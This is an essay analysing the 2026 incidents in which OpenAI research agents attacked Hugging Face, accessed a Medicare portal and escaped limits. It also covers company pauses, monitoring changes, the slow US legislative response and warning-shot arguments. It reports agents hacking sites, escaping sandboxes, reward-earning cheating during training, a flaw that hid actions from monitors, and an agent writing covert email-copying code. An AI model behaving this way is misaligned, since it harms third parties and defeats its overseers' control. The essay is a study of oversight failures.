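Making the research systems safe again took much longer than stopping the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, 39 days after identifying its agents as the attackers. Some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September.

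OpenAI announced the pause in August but may have reacted earlier. The attack was one of the reasons for the pause, and Astra's possible Critical rating was another. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have paused after the attack alone.

OpenAI also changed how it decides whether to pause an activity. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing is now the default in these cases, whereas in June the staff had needed a reason to stop a test. This change could cut recognition lag from weeks to about an hour if the monitoring detects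 the problem.

### The later incidents

The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Sources differ on when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped some training immediately and the rest a few days later.

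In another case, it took far longer to notify those affected. On 18 June, AI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

The table gives times in days from the start of each incident. Its last column covers rules for AI developers that the United States adopted in response, up to 4 December 2026.

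| Incident | Recognition | Company's halt | Binding US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 84 days until notice to the Australian government | – | None after 169 days |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 5 days until Hugging Face's disclosure, 9 until OpenAI identified its agents | 9 days for the hacking tests, 14 for the research model, 38 until the announcement of the two-week pause | None after 146 days |
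| Research model's internet access, 20 September | 5 days at most | 5 days at most | None after 75 days |

The table includes only incidents that somebody has found, and those found soonest appear in it first, so it cannot show that OpenAI's recognition lag had fallen to less than a week. Suppose ten incidents happen in one month, and people find half within a week and the other half after six months. Anyone measuring the lag at the end of that month would see only five incidents, all with a lag of a week or less.

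Later disclosures suggest that this bias is large. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed four others, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

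Outsiders were sometimes the first to tell the public about an incident. According to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

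During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A 30-minute rule can't shorten the lag for actions that aren't monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected safeguards on its public products, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

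### The slower response of governments

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

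OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Instead, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA (2026), *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). No law requires them to meet those dates, but if they do, the auditors will be in place 173 days after the attack began and the standards after 204.

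Several binding laws were already in progress before the incidents, so the incidents did not cause them, but their start dates are a useful comparison. The US dates come from a review by the lawyer Jonathan Tam (Tam, in *United States*), and the European dates come from the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

| Law | Start | Days after 11 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
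| California: published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents | January 2026 | Already in force |
| New York: the RAISE Act, on the safety of advanced models | 1 January 2027 | 174 |
| European Union: first group of postponed duties for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 | 509 |
| Illinois: yearly independent audits | 2028 | At least 539 |
| European Union: second group of postponed duties | 2 August 2028 | 753 |

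The law that was already in force did not prevent the attack. The European duties mostly concern AI used for purposes such as hiring, so even with an early start date they would do little about agents that escape from a laboratory.

A new federal law would probably take even longer to have its full effect. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious proposals before Congress in early December and judge the SAFE AI Act, then a discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to issue emergency orders halting a system would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about two years after the attack and four months after the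 date by which OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher.

January is also optimistic. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes. For this reason, Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, although both parties support some kind of rules for advanced models.

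Courts can act under existing laws. On 16 November, 128 days after the attack began, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he called the attack one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI answered that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations, and a judgment could take years.

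### Whether warning shots lead to action

Some people hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that makes society act against a larger risk. It helps only if it persuades people that the larger risk is real while they still have time to respond. Yudkowsky had already argued that AI would have no fire alarm. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, he and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give several reasons why it is unwise to count on such a warning. The events of 2026 offer a first test of those reasons.

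They expect the warning signs to be ambiguous. In laboratory experiments, AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape, but most people were unconcerned, partly because each case was rare or contrived. They predict that each new attempt will seem familiar until one succeeds.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some of its training, members of Congress introduced several bills, and the companies accepted outside audits. People didn't lose interest in the subject after 80 or more incidents, at least within five months. But Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to the truth about governments. In late September, Trump still believed that fears about AI were overblown, according to Condon, and no binding federal rule followed.

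They also argue that a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover, so any warning shot will come from a weaker system. People may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say the danger was bad users, or that they needed to build smarter AI for defence.

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is harder to accept now that so many other incidents are known. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be sensible, but it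 is close to the response Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

Others connected the attack with the larger risk. Stuart Russell called it a significant loss of control and warned that similar events could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growing capabilities would apply to AI that improves itself, which is a very different problem from a security hole. Different groups learned different lessons from the attack, and it isn't settled which of them will shape the law.

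Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from their failures the way engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and materials and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

OpenAI reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute, and found that cheating had increased during training because some of it had earned rewards. It understands the models themselves less well. In November, it disclosed that an agent had written programs to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI thought its training against a different kind of attack might be the cause, but was uncertain. OpenAI contained the September incident, but a model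 had got past its limits within a month of the restart, despite the repairs.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as evidence that shocks rarely lead to the right reforms. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone could have prompted governments to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. Instead, most of that research continued, and the issue became more partisan. Public concern about AI may also be failing to produce the right reforms. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Those measures may slow construction, but they don't help detect an agent that has escaped.

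Nobody can yet say whether the warning came too late. People regained control of these systems and the known damage was limited, so there was time to respond to this generation of AI. The time left before a much more dangerous generation depends on how quickly AI capabilities advance during takeoff, and five months of incidents provide little evidence about that speed.

### Preparing the response beforehand

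Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should start work now so they can use a warning shot if one comes. They cite the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to topple its government, and the shock gave them an opportunity. The example supports their claim about how politics works, but it is also a good reason for caution, because a plan that is ready when a crisis comes may be adopted whether or not it fits.

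On the whole, the incidents are evidence for preparing in advance. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but there was no agreed trigger for doing so. The company has since begun writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may order a halt, and its next known response took days instead of weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the September incident was smaller and everyone was already alert.

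Legislators also seem to benefit from preparation. The Kill Switch bill appeared so soon after the disclosure that its sponsors had probably done much of the work beforehand, though its exemption for tests suggests they had imagined a different kind of incident. A power to halt any system that causes serious harm, wherever the harm began, would be more likely to cover the next incident. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act are closer to such a power.

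In November, members of the House of Representatives formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. The same month, California published recommendations for AI safety laws, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Reporting deadlines would help. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days. Under a similar limit, counted from the day of access, the report on the Medicare incident would have been due on 3 July, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a deadline is of limited use without better monitoring.

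### Slowing development to gain time

If governments need years and AI companies keep accelerating, one option is to slow the companies down. AI company employees called for this in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of gaining an "extra year or two" and proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026).

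Evaluators could shorten recognition lag, but they don't slow anything by themselves. The two companies adopted the part of the plan they could carry out alone, but the part that would gain a year depends on their rivals.

An extra year could make a large difference, but only if people keep preparing at the same pace. Suppose, for illustration, that the point of no return is March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures would start four months too late. If a slowdown moved the point of no return to March 2029, they would start eight months before it. But if Congress responded to the slowdown by debating the bill for another year, the measures would again start four months too late.

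The slowdown would also have to be much larger than anything companies have tried. March 2028 is 15 months after December 2026. Adding a year to those 15 months would require progress to slow to about 56% of its expected pace, and adding two years would require it to slow to 38%. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. A year is almost 15 times as long as those 25 days combined, and other work continued during at least the first pause.

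Short pauses can still be useful when a company knows what it needs to fix, as OpenAI did in September. Bostrom's timing model also often favours a brief pause once a powerful system exists. But short pauses don't give laws and institutions the years they need.

The US government objects that slowing down would give up the country's lead. In September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress because "we're leading China by a lot". If the lead is that large, the country could give up some of it. If China's lag in AI generally were the four to seven months that AISI found for open models in hacking, the United States could slow down for a few months and stay ahead. But Chinese companies would catch up during a slowdown of a year or two unless they slowed down too.

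Trump's objection is therefore stronger against a long slowdown by one country than against a short or joint one. In the same month, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and countries would still need a way to check that others were complying with any limit.

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the whole industry did not have to slow down. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). Delaying only the models that seem dangerous is less disruptive than a general slowdown. OpenAI's pauses are further evidence that companies will sometimes stop without being forced to.

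Relying on each company to stop itself works only if the company recognises the danger in time and is able to act on it. OpenAI took 55 days after its first observation to discover that its agents had attacked someone. The companies least likely to notice a problem, or most afraid of falling behind competitors, would also be the least likely to pause. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by letting the government limit capability growth at every company it covers. In December 2026 the Act was still a draft, and no general slowdown had begun.
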